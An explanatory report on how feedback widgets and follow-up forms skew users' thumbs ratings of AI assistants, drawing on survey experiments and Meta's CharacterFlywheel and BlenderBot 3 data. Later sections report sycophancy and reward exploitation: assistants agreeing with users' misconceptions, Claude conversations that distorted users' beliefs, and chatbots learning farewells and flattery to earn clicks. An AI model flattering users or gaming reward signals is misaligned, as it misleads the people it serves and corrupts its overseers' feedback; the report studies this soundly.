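A later web experiment supports the burden explanation using a different type of question. Eckman and Kreuter (2018), in *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, asked 1,102 people in Germany about every employer they had worked for and every place they had lived. Half of them first gave the number of employers or places, then answered four questions about each. The other half answered the same questions about one employer or place, then said whether there was another, and so on. The second group could see that each additional report would lead to four more questions, and they reported about one fewer employer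 or place per topic than the first group.

For the 679 people who agreed to it, the researchers compared the reported number of employers with social security records. People who had given the number first were correct more often, and undercounts were more common in the other group. In the full sample, 29 people in the second group denied ever having had an employer, compared with two in the first, although the researchers had selected only people with a job on record. (Only the second group had a yes/no question about ever having been employed, which made the false answer easier to give.)

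Respondents also react to how easily they can see that a yes brings more questions. *The Salience of Survey Burden and Its Effect on Response Behavior* (Kreuter, Eckman and Tourangeau, 2020) reports experiments in which people said yes less often when the screen greyed out the items that a no had let them skip. They said yes more often when the follow-ups varied slightly from one filter question to the next, and changes of topic made the pattern less noticeable. A thumbs-down form is usually the same every time, so it should be easy to learn. But users do other things between ratings, which may make the form less noticeable than survey follow-ups that arrive one after another.

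The learning doesn't seem to build up over longer periods. In *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, Bach and Eckman (2018) suspected that people who had seen the interleafed format in April would say no even more readily in May, but they found no support for this. Eckman reports a similar result for more than 10,000 people who completed four waves of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, a government survey of household spending. Their answers tended to improve over time. By analogy, a user who sees the form every few weeks may not become steadily less willing to complain.

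People also use assistants on phones, where forms are more tedious to fill in. Daikeler, Bach and colleagues, in *Motivated Misreporting in Smartphone Surveys*, randomly assigned 3,517 members of a German online panel to answer on a phone or a computer. On both devices, the interleafed format produced fewer yeses than the grouped one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, phone users were no more likely than computer users to avoid the follow-ups. But they gave lower-quality answers to the follow-ups, so the reasons users submit from phones may be less informative even if phones don't reduce the number of complaints.

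### Why designers still ask straight away

People answer follow-up questions better while the subject is fresh, which favors the interleafed format and helps explain why a company might want its form to open immediately. Kreuter and colleagues found more missing answers to the follow-ups in the grouped format, and Eckman and Kreuter found the same among people who had committed to a number of employers or places in advance. That group left an average of 0.6 of the four follow-up questions unanswered for the first employer or place and 2.6 for the seventh, although the seventh was more recent and should have been easier to remember. People who decided after each description whether to report another left fewer questions unanswered as they went on, perhaps because they didn't mention employers or places they couldn't describe.

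Clark-Fobia, Kephart and Nelson (2018) observed the difficulty directly in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, for which US Census Bureau staff interviewed 59 people using parts of the Consumer Expenditure Survey. In the grouped format, people could answer dozens of filter questions before being asked more about a purchase they had mentioned. By then, some had forgotten saying yes, and others described the wrong item. "The grouping was a disaster," one interviewer wrote of a respondent. Of the 15 people who tried both formats, ten strongly preferred the interleafed one. The study could not check whether the answers were true, so it shows only what made the questions hard to answer.

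Users can explain what is wrong with an answer more easily right after receiving it than the next day. A form shown immediately is therefore likely to get better explanations, possibly from fewer people. That may suit a team looking for faults. The missing complaints matter more to a team that wants to know how often the assistant fails, or to train a model on a fair sample of its failures.

### When people answered yes anyway

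The strongest contrary result comes from a task that looks more like rating an assistant than a shopping survey does. Hsieh, Eckman and colleagues, in *Data Quality Concerns in Scientific Tasks*, paid coders to examine 40 photographs of buildings in Haiti and say whether they could see a beam, a column, a slab and a wall in each. Each yes led to questions about damage, so saying no would have saved work, especially in the interleafed format. Yet coders in that format reported an average of 87.1 visible elements, compared with 68.7 in the grouped format. They also reported slightly more damage, with 53.1 yeses compared with 49.3.

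Hsieh and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and don't explain the reversal. Payment may have played a part. Half of the coders who finished came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs where workers have an approval record to protect, and half came from an online panel. The Mechanical Turk workers said yes far more often, which suggests that they were trying harder, but this doesn't explain why the results differed between formats. Judging the damage to one wall may have made coders look more carefully for the next, or the interleafed version may have driven away the least patient coders. Only 141 of 342 Mechanical Turk workers and 141 of 372 panel members completed the task, so even a modest difference between the formats in who gave up could have affected the averages.

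The same project included a conventional survey about shopping and leisure, and the usual shortage of yeses appeared only among the Mechanical Turk workers. *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, a poster on the project by Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues, reports no significant difference between the formats across both groups. In the clothing section, people gave an average of 2.5 noes to six filter questions in the interleafed format and 2.2 in the grouped one. In the leisure section, the average was 2.7 in both. Hsieh and colleagues point out that the panel members may have been honest in both formats or cut corners in both, and a comparison between formats can't distinguish these possibilities.

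Some people also volunteer for extra questions. In Eckman and Kreuter's experiment, people who had given the number of employers or places in advance could add more at the end, when they already knew that each one led to follow-up questions. 22% of them did, and one person added six employers. Answering the follow-ups had probably helped them remember more. A thumbs-down form could have a similar effect, since a user who reads "inaccurate" in the menu may think of a second error to mention.

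### A form added to the 1,000-answer example

A form's effect on the ratings depends on which users it discourages from complaining. The assistant in the earlier example satisfies users with 800 of its 1,000 answers, and they click thumbs-up on 2% of those, which gives 16 positive ratings. Suppose the 200 bad answers consist of 150 mild failures, such as a summary with a clumsy sentence, and 50 severe ones, such as an invented legal case. Without a form, users click thumbs-down on 5% of the mild failures and 9% of the severe ones. On average, that gives 7.5 mild complaints and 4.5 severe ones, or 12 in total, and the dashboard shows 57% approval as before.

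Suppose the company adds a follow-up form to negative ratings. Users with a mild complaint find it too much trouble, so the response rate for mild failures drops to 1%. Users with a severe complaint are annoyed enough to click as often as before. The company now gets 1.5 mild complaints and 4.5 severe ones. With 16 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, apparent approval rises from 57% to 73% and the response ratio κ falls from 3 to 1.5, although the assistant hasn't changed.

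The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Response to mild failures | Response to severe failures | Mild complaints | Severe complaints | Apparent approval | Mild share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 5% | 9% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 57% | 62.5% |
| Form deters mild complaints | 1% | 9% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 73% | 25% |
| Form deters both equally | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.75 | 2.25 | 73% | 62.5% |
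| Form deters mild complaints and attracts severe ones | 1% | 21% | 1.5 | 10.5 | 57% | 12.5% |

True approval is 80% in every row, so the form in the second row makes the approval figure more accurate, but it also makes the complaints less representative. Mild failures are 75% of all bad answers, yet their share of the complaints falls from 62.5% to 25%. A team that used the complaints to decide what to fix would conclude that the assistant's typical failure was severe. The team couldn't detect this problem from the approval figure, because the form in the third row produces the same 73% without changing the mix of complaints. The mix changes most in the last row, where approval doesn't change.

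These response rates are invented, but evidence from eBay offers some support for the assumption that mild complaints are easier to lose. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that mildly dissatisfied buyers there left feedback far less often than very dissatisfied ones. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) cites Nosko and Tadelis for the similar finding that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

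On eBay, however, one deterrent to complaining was the risk of retaliation. The eBay results make it plausible that people with small grievances are the first to stay silent when complaining takes effort or carries risk, but they don't show how many people a menu and a text box would deter.

The survey experiments give a rough idea of the effect's size. The interleafed format eliminated between 7% and 18% of yes answers in the four datasets, while the form in the example eliminates half of the negative ratings. Losses of 7% to 18% would leave the company with about 10 or 11 thumbs-down and raise apparent approval from 57% to between 59% and 62%. To reach 73%, a form would have to discourage complaints several times as strongly as follow-up questions discouraged yes answers in the surveys.

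### How far the comparison holds

A survey respondent usually has to give a false answer to avoid the follow-ups, but a user of an assistant can simply not click. She would gain nothing more by giving a bad answer a false thumbs-up, so a follow-up form is more likely to cause missing ratings than false ones. The formula for the observed share still applies, with a lower *r*_down. Because not clicking is so easy, the loss could be larger than in surveys.

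People who rarely give feedback might also be especially quick to avoid extra work. Bach and colleagues tested a version of this idea by estimating how likely each person had been to take part in the survey, then comparing the least likely quarter of respondents with the most likely quarter. If reluctance led to misreporting, the gap between formats would be wider among the reluctant. It was 1.75 percentage points wider in the first Dutch wave, less than one point wider in the second Dutch wave and the American survey, and slightly narrower in the German survey. None of these differences was statistically significant.

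This is mildly reassuring, but even the reluctant respondents were cooperative compared with people who use assistants. The quarter least likely to take part had, on average, an estimated 20% chance of doing so in the German survey and about a 50% chance in the others. The survey results may not apply to people who respond as rarely as the Cider Chat developers did.

The comparison is also weakened because survey respondents have more chances to learn that some answers bring follow-up questions. A respondent meets a dozen or more filter questions in one sitting, and the effect grows with their number. The Cider Chat developers left roughly one rating for every two people in nine weeks. At that rate, most users would seldom see a thumbs-down form, and a form can't discourage users who don't expect it. Some may have learned to expect one from other products, though.

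When someone clicks thumbs-down for the first time, the form can only affect what they do after the click. Suppose the form surprises 12 dissatisfied users, and half of them, all with mild complaints, close it. If the company discarded unfinished ratings, as Joule does, it would count 6 thumbs-down and see 73% approval. If it kept the first click, as Copilot does, it would count all 12 and see the original 57%. But it would have explanations from only 6 users, and three quarters of those would be about severe failures, so the written feedback would be as skewed as in the second row of the table. A user who already knows about the form and decides not to click leaves no rating under either rule.

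The burden is also smaller than in a survey. Respondents in the four datasets had to answer up to six follow-up questions for every yes, while a user who gives a thumbs-down may only have to pick one option from a menu and may be able to close the form instead. Harder follow-ups had a larger effect in Kreuter and colleagues' experiment, so a short form that is easy to dismiss should discourage fewer people than a long one.

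Some users may also want the form. Someone who has lost an afternoon to an assistant's mistake might ignore a bare thumbs-down, which seems to have no effect, but use a text box to explain what happened. The last row of the table covers this case. The response rate for severe failures has to rise from 9% to 21% to replace the lost mild complaints exactly. A smaller rise would still offset part of the loss, and it would tilt the complaints even further towards severe failures.

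No published experiment appears to have settled the question by randomly assigning users of an assistant to a thumbs-down button with or without a follow-up form. The survey evidence gives reason to expect that forms suppress some negative ratings, but the crowdsourcing results show that extra questions don't always have this effect. A company could measure the effect by running such an experiment and recording every first click in both groups. If the group with the form clicked thumbs-down less often, the form would be deterring complaints before the click. Within that group, the gap between clicks and submitted forms would show how many users gave up after clicking.

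## What a positive click without a reason records

When a widget asks for a reason only after a thumbs-down, the developer gets explanations for some complaints but none for praise. A thumbs-up could mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant to read, that it agreed with the user, that it completed a long task, or that the user wanted to say thank you. All of these become the same label, 1, in the training data.

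Typed praise gives a developer more information than a click. Nam and colleagues quote a message to Cider Chat in which the user begins "Thanks, that fixed the build error" and adds that a second suggestion worked too. A thumbs-up would have recorded the user's satisfaction but neither of those details. *WildFeedback* (2024) sorts signs of satisfaction in users' messages into categories such as thanking the assistant, learning something, following its advice, sharing personal details, joking with it and ending the conversation on a good note, but a user can do most of these after a wrong answer.

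Users may not know whether an answer was right. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model served simulated customers and learned each night from the attempts they seemed to approve of. The customers could see the conversation but not the database the model was supposed to change. A second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it picked as lessons were failures for which the customers had thanked the first model. Simulated customers can't show how often real people thank an assistant that has failed them, but the same problem can arise wherever users can't check the result, such as when they ask for a summary of a contract they haven't read.

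Anthropic's thumbs data suggests a similar pattern among real users. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of thumbs-up was above the baseline in conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of Claude. The share was well below the baseline when there were signs that Claude had distorted the user's value judgments or actions. Those conversations often included expressions of regret, so users seem to have given lower ratings when they noticed the harm.

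### Which turn earned the click, and why

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment means working out which action led to a reward. With a thumbs-up, the developer has to work out which turn prompted the click and then what the user liked about that turn.

It is often unclear which turn a thumbs-up refers to. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), the Microsoft study that used thumbs as an answer key, treated one thumb as the label for a whole conversation. The ratings in Anthropic's data also applied to whole conversations. If a user corrects an assistant three times and then clicks thumbs-up, the label covers the three bad answers as well as the good one.

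Comparisons avoid part of this problem. Let *x* be the conversation so far and *y* the next answer, and suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of two parts:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*, *y*)

The first part depends only on the conversation, such as how cheerful the user is, and the second on the answer. When an annotator compares two answers to the same conversation, training uses only the difference between their scores, and *u*(*x*) cancels:

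*g*(*x*, *y*ₐ) − *g*(*x*, *y*ᵦ) = *v*(*x*, *y*ₐ) − *v*(*x*, *y*ᵦ)

With single ratings, there is no subtraction to cancel *u*(*x*), the part of the score that doesn't depend on the answer. If cheerful users click thumbs-up more often, a reward model can predict many of the ratings from *u*(*x*) while learning little about the answers. This doesn't help train an assistant, because training depends on identifying the best of several answers to the same conversation.

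In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested whether a reward model can be trained without paired answers. They took a public Anthropic dataset of pairs, discarded one answer from each at random, and labelled the other 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. Using single labels instead of pairs therefore does little harm by itself. However, the random choice gave every conversation an even chance of a positive label, so *u*(*x*) could not predict anything, whereas real users' clicks don't give every conversation an even chance.

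Even when the developer knows which turn a user liked, that turn may have several features that users like. In the same project, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. Messages with hearts tended to encourage the user, end a conversation on a good note, or give a factual answer that seemed correct. The reward model predicted hearts well but was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

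### Meta's case against training directly on thumbs-up

Meta encountered these problems again with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. Users talk to the characters for entertainment and company, and the thumbs-up is one of several emoji reactions they can add to a message. This makes it a looser measure than a rating button under an office assistant's answer.

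Meta's main reward came from a preference model trained on comparisons by paid annotators. The team also trained models to predict what users would do after a message, including whether they would react with a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These models mostly learned from a label of 1 if the user took that action and 0 otherwise, so a message that got no reaction counted as a 0.

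In a small study, the thumbs-up model's comparisons of chatbot versions closely matched the preference model's, and its scores rose from version 7 to version 12. Meta nevertheless judged thumbs-up models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

The first is delay. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that came later, so the model learned to give long answers rather than ask questions. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied when an assistant recommends a restaurant immediately, and 90% when it first asks about their budget. If 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, always on the recommendation, an immediate recommendation gets a thumbs-up 1.2% of the time and one that follows a question gets it 1.8% of the time. The question gets none. A model that scores each message separately would mark the question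 down, even though asking it satisfied more users. Meta's reinforcement learning improved one response at a time within a fixed conversation, so it could not credit the question for a thumbs-up on the later answer.

Friendly endings caused a different bias. Users typically clicked at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. They give no figures, but Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Chatbots trained partly to earn hearts ended about half as many responses with a question such as "How can I help you further?"

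Meta also found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied considerably by task, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can use this difference to predict labels by recognising the task. Suppose role-play and image generation each supply half of the data, and 90% of role-play labels are positive but only 50% of image labels are. A model that always guesses "positive" would be right 70% of the time without assessing the answers.

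Finally, the models gave too much weight to earlier turns. If a user had already sounded pleased, the model could predict a thumbs-up mostly from that rather than from the latest response. This and the differences between tasks are examples of *u*(*x*) dominating the prediction.

Better click data would not remove every bias that comes from earlier turns. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the model could not reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this increase to the chatbot imitating the style of the conversation so far.

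Meta still uses the thumbs-up model, but for rejection sampling. As in best-of-*n*, the system picks the highest-scoring of several responses, but it then adds that response to the training examples if the score is high enough. The thumbs-up model and the preference model both contribute to the ranking. This limits how far the chatbot can exploit the thumbs-up model's mistakes, because it learns from a fixed set of chosen responses instead of continually searching for higher scores.

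Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12 as a reason for caution, but that version did not test training on thumbs. Its problem was a reward model trained on annotators' judgments of user conversations. That model gave version 12 a 70.7% win rate over its predecessor, while a reward model trained on internal conversations gave it only 43.7%. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The thumbs-up model's scores had kept rising up to version 12, so they would not have revealed the problem either.

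The case against direct training is based only on Meta's observations of a social product, and Meta published no measurements for any of its four reasons. Delayed clicks and friendly endings could easily affect office assistants too, but the differences between tasks might be smaller in a product that people don't use for romantic conversations.

### Politeness, encouragement and agreement

Survey researchers have long known that acquiescence and courtesy bias inflate positive answers. Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes, which complicated the filter-question experiments, and courtesy bias is the tendency to give the answer that seems polite or welcome. Neither fits a thumbs widget exactly, because there is no yes/no question and no interviewer. But an assistant converses like a person, so some users may be polite to it out of habit.

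Kongsilp's experiments show how politeness can mislead a system that learns from its users. One model, built to interpret users' reactions, classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with more than 90% confidence. A later version made similar mistakes with simulated shoppers who gave up politely. In three of five runs, the shopping assistant's performance collapsed after it learned from such failures on the first night. Across 97 runs, final results tended to be worse when failures made up a larger share of the examples the assistant learned from (rank correlation −0.81). The assistants were small models and the reactions were typed, so larger models that learn from clicks may be more robust.

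People who teach machines also tend to be generous with praise. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Thomaz and Breazeal with finding that human teachers preferred rewarding a learning program to punishing it, which Knox and Stone later confirmed. In one of Knox and Stone's studies, 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to a program that played Tetris terribly, according to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025). Too much praise can trap a learning program in a loop of moves that keeps earning reward, so it never finishes the task.

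Teachers' standards also shifted with the learner's earlier behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well in its first two episodes. The workers then gave feedback on the dog's first step in the final episode. The average score was slightly positive (9.8) after bad behaviour and −18.3 after passable behaviour. Similarly, an assistant's third draft might earn a thumbs-up because the first two were bad.

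These participants had agreed to be teachers, and people giving other kinds of feedback aren't always as generous. The developers who used Cider Chat, for example, wrote far more negative messages than positive ones. The teachers' positivity is a reason to check whether users click thumbs-up for poor answers, but it doesn't show how many do.

The evidence about agreement is stronger. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the annotators' choice from a weighted sum of the features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the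 choices held back for testing, which made it roughly as accurate as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, although no feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also preferred the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each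 agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. Training against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

Those judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves, but a user who clicks thumbs-up may be rewarding an answer that flattered her own view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studies a closer case. In an experiment with hypothetical conflicts, participants who got a sycophantic response rated its quality 0.63 points higher than other participants rated a non-sycophantic one, and they rated their likelihood of returning 0.82 points higher. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

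Whether training strengthens agreement depends on how the reward model scores it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the initial direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the assistant's answers before training. If *a* is the share of those answers that agree with the user, and *R*_agree and *R*_other are the average rewards of the answers that do and don't, the covariance is:

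*a*(1 − *a*) · ( *R*_agree − *R*_other )

Agreement therefore starts to increase whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers, even if the most accurate answers score higher than the average for either group. In Shapira and colleagues' computational experiments, such gaps in average score were common and changed behaviour in every configuration.

The 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Selecting answers with a standard Anthropic preference model barely changed the rate of harmful deference on 360 prompts written to invite it. But raw thumbs ratings were more clearly skewed towards the risky conversations than that model's scores were, so training on thumbs alone could be worse than current practice.

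### Cleaning only the negative ratings

A written reason lets a team check whether a complaint should count. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran this check in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using complaints that users had typed during real conversations. A language model decided whether each complaint would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. If someone asked only for a pasta recipe and then requested a vegan version, the request would be useful to that user but would fail because it reveals no fault in the original answer. In a human check of 165 decisions, 86.1% were correct.

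The researchers left out positive feedback because they were studying how to repair answers. That made sense for their purpose, but a company that filters its negative ratings and keeps every positive one will skew its training data.

Suppose that a quarter of the 16 thumbs-up and a quarter of the 12 thumbs-down in the earlier example are misleading. Four users clicked thumbs-up out of politeness, and three clicked thumbs-down because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. The company identifies the three misleading thumbs-down from their written reasons and deletes them. That leaves 16 positive ratings and 9 negative ones, so apparent approval rises from 57% to 64%. If the company could also delete the four misleading thumbs-up, it would have 12 and 9, and approval would return to 57%.

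Discarding a share *d* of the negative ratings multiplies the response ratio κ by (1 − *d*), as if fewer dissatisfied users had clicked. In the example, κ falls from 3 to 2.25. True approval is 80%, so the dashboard figure becomes more accurate. But all the remaining negative labels are sound, while a quarter of the positive ones still train the reward model to favour the wrong answers.

Without reasons, a team has to judge positive ratings from the conversation itself, which is harder. Han and colleagues noticed that their heart model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward an assistant for refusing. Using a safety classifier to remove the examples that caused this helped only marginally, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward.

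Reasons also help fix answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked two language models to repair them with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the error.

| Feedback | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
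| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row resembles a bare thumbs-down. It helped a little because it prompted the model to look for an error. After a bare thumbs-up, a developer knows only that something in the answer may be worth keeping. The feedback in this experiment was better than most users would write, since the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it.

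The imbalance is smaller where users can explain either rating, as in Claude, Gemini and Copilot, if they do so. A thumbs-up without a reason could also be reliable enough to need no cleaning. Researchers can use Meta's public BlenderBot 3 data to compare the accuracy of likes and of dislikes given for different reasons.

### When large numbers help

A company with millions of ratings might expect the misleading ones to cancel out. Some do. Suppose that a fraction ε of users hit the wrong thumb by accident, whatever the answer. If a share *s* of an answer's raters like it, its expected share of thumbs-up is:

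*s*(1 − ε) + (1 − *s*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*s*

If 10% of clicks are flipped at random (ε = 10%), an answer that 80% of raters like gets 74% thumbs-up, and one that 60% like gets 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better-liked answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. With enough ratings, a reward model can learn the right order.

Nie and colleagues found that reward models can tolerate a good deal of disagreement among annotators. Three annotators judged each pair of responses. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair matched 71.0% of unanimous verdicts, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous verdicts and 66.8% before training. The annotators judged how engaging the responses were, and the researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

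Averaging works in these cases because the errors have no consistent connection with the content of the answers. Clicks for farewells and flattery depend on that content, so more data makes the pattern easier to learn. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary messages and 0.2% of messages containing "bye" receive a heart. In a sample of a thousand of each, about one ordinary message and two "bye" messages would have hearts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With a million of each, the difference would be clear, at about 1,000 hearts and 2,000. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and farewells were often among the responses it scored highest.

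## What BlenderBot 3's public ratings show

Companies seldom publish the ratings that users give their assistants, but Meta did for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to the public in August 2022. The chatbot was much weaker than today's assistants, and Meta built it more for conversation than for work. But its feedback interface was asymmetric, asking users for a reason only after a thumbs-down. Meta also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages, including thousands that no user had rated, so outsiders can compare the users' ratings with the crowdworkers' judgments of both rated and unrated messages.

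*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the data Meta released, which include more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback from adults in the United States who had agreed to share them. The researchers analysed 227,637 of these conversations, held between 5 August and 17 November 2022, in which the chatbot sent about 2.8 million messages.

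### The menu behind the thumbs-down

Users could click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on each message. According to Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3*, those who clicked thumbs-down could mark the message as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or something else. In the screenshots that Xu and colleagues published, the user picks a reason and writes a comment, and the chatbot then tries to recover. Users therefore got something in return for complaining, which most thumbs-down forms don't offer. A permanent banner also told users that the model had problems and that their feedback could improve it.

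In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, 31% of users gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating. Users rated about 4% of the chatbot's messages, compared with the 0.6% that Nam and colleagues found among developers using Cider Chat. People who visit a research demo and read a banner asking for help are probably more willing to rate messages than people in the middle of work.

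The published figures divide the dislikes into four categories: off topic, nonsensical, inappropriate and other. These add up to the thumbs-down total, so there is no separate category for users who clicked thumbs-down and then closed the menu. Meta may have discarded those ratings or filed them under "other", so the figures don't show how many users the menu deterred.

For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues watched 40 paid participants use the chatbot. Some found that rating a message interrupted the conversation. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one said. The researchers suggest that people may rate less when a conversation is more engaging, in which case the best conversations would receive too few thumbs-ups.

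Their own experiment gives this idea little support. Half the participants saw a version with a simple cartoon face, and they rated the chatbot more engaging than the others did (3.8 against 3.2 out of 5). They also said they were more willing to give feedback (4.1 against 3.6), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### A second opinion on the messages

Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message good or bad, and the majority verdict counted. Xu and colleagues then compared these verdicts with what users had clicked.

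| User's reaction | Chatbot messages | Sample checked | Good, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Disliked: other | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked: off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers agreed with most complaints that a message was off topic, but they thought 70.5% of the messages in the "other" category were good, not far below the figure for unrated messages. A developer could therefore use users' stated reasons to give off-topic complaints more weight than "other" complaints. Likes can't be weighted this way because the interface never asked users what they liked. Dropping the "other" complaints while keeping every like would again clean only one side of the data.

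Xu and colleagues don't combine these figures into totals. The rounded totals in the table below come from multiplying each count by the crowdworkers' percentage, which assumes that the checked messages were typical of their group.

| | Good messages | Bad messages |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 46,000 | 5,300 |
| Disliked | 27,200 | 28,600 |
| No rating | 2,176,000 | 462,000 |
| Total | 2,250,000 | 496,000 |
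| Share with a rating | 3.3% | 6.8% |

By this calculation, about 82% of the chatbot's messages were good, but only 48% of the ratings were positive, partly because bad messages were about twice as likely as good ones to get a rating. Even so, 93% of the bad messages got no rating.

About 49% of the dislikes fell on messages that the crowdworkers considered good. This can happen without careless clicking. Users disliked only 1.2% of the good messages and 5.8% of the bad ones, but there were four and a half times as many good messages, so both groups received almost the same number of dislikes.

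Meta could learn considerably more from a dislike than from a like, even though crowdworkers agreed with about 90% of likes and only 51% of dislikes. Because most messages were good, a user who clicked thumbs-up at random would have matched the crowdworkers 82% of the time, while random thumbs-downs would have matched them 18% of the time. Likes therefore beat chance by about 8 percentage points and dislikes by about 33.

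These mismatches also complicate any estimate of the response ratio κ. If the crowdworkers' verdicts matched users' real opinions, κ would have to be about 4.9 for the formula to turn 82% into an observed share of 48%. The formula assumes that users like only good messages and dislike only bad ones. Counting only those clicks (likes on 2.0% of good messages and dislikes on 5.8% of bad ones) gives a ratio of 2.8. Both estimates suggest that unhappy users were more inclined to rate, but they are too far apart for a precise correction.

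The paper's numbers are not fully consistent. Its percentages imply about 123,000 ratings, 51% of them positive, but the counts in the first table add up to 107,136, and the researchers trained on 94,428. The text also says that users liked 2.6% of messages, but that fits only the better-behaved conversations, and the overall figure is 2.26%. These discrepancies don't change the broad result that roughly half of the ratings were negative.

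### Reasons for caution

It would be a mistake to read 49% as the share of dislikes that were wrong, because the crowdworkers had not taken part in the conversations they judged. A user may dislike a sensible reply because it ignores something she mentioned ten minutes earlier or because she wanted a different kind of joke, and a crowdworker may see nothing wrong with it. Xu and colleagues take the frequent disagreement as a sign that conversation is hard to judge.

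The visitors were unusual too. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. After the launch, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook, or Meta and its chief executive. Visitors who had come through a small advertising campaign before the launch behaved much better, so publicity affected who was there to give feedback.

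Adversarial users liked and disliked messages less often than other users did, and the drop was larger for likes. The published percentages imply that about 48% of their ratings were positive, compared with 52% in the other conversations. Crowdworkers judged 77.2% of the chatbot's messages good in adversarial conversations and 85.5% in the rest. A company that compared the two groups by user ratings alone would have seen only about half of the difference the crowdworkers found.

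These data also cannot isolate the effect of the menu, because every user had the same interface. The public ratings made the chatbot look much worse than the crowdworkers thought it was, but dissatisfied users might have clicked more or less often if no menu had followed.

### A reward model trained on clicks

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to classify messages as good or bad, and tested it on messages where all three crowdworkers had agreed. The model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on users' ratings alone, and 82.0% when the researchers removed ratings from apparently unreliable users. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the cleaned user ratings raised this to 89.2%.

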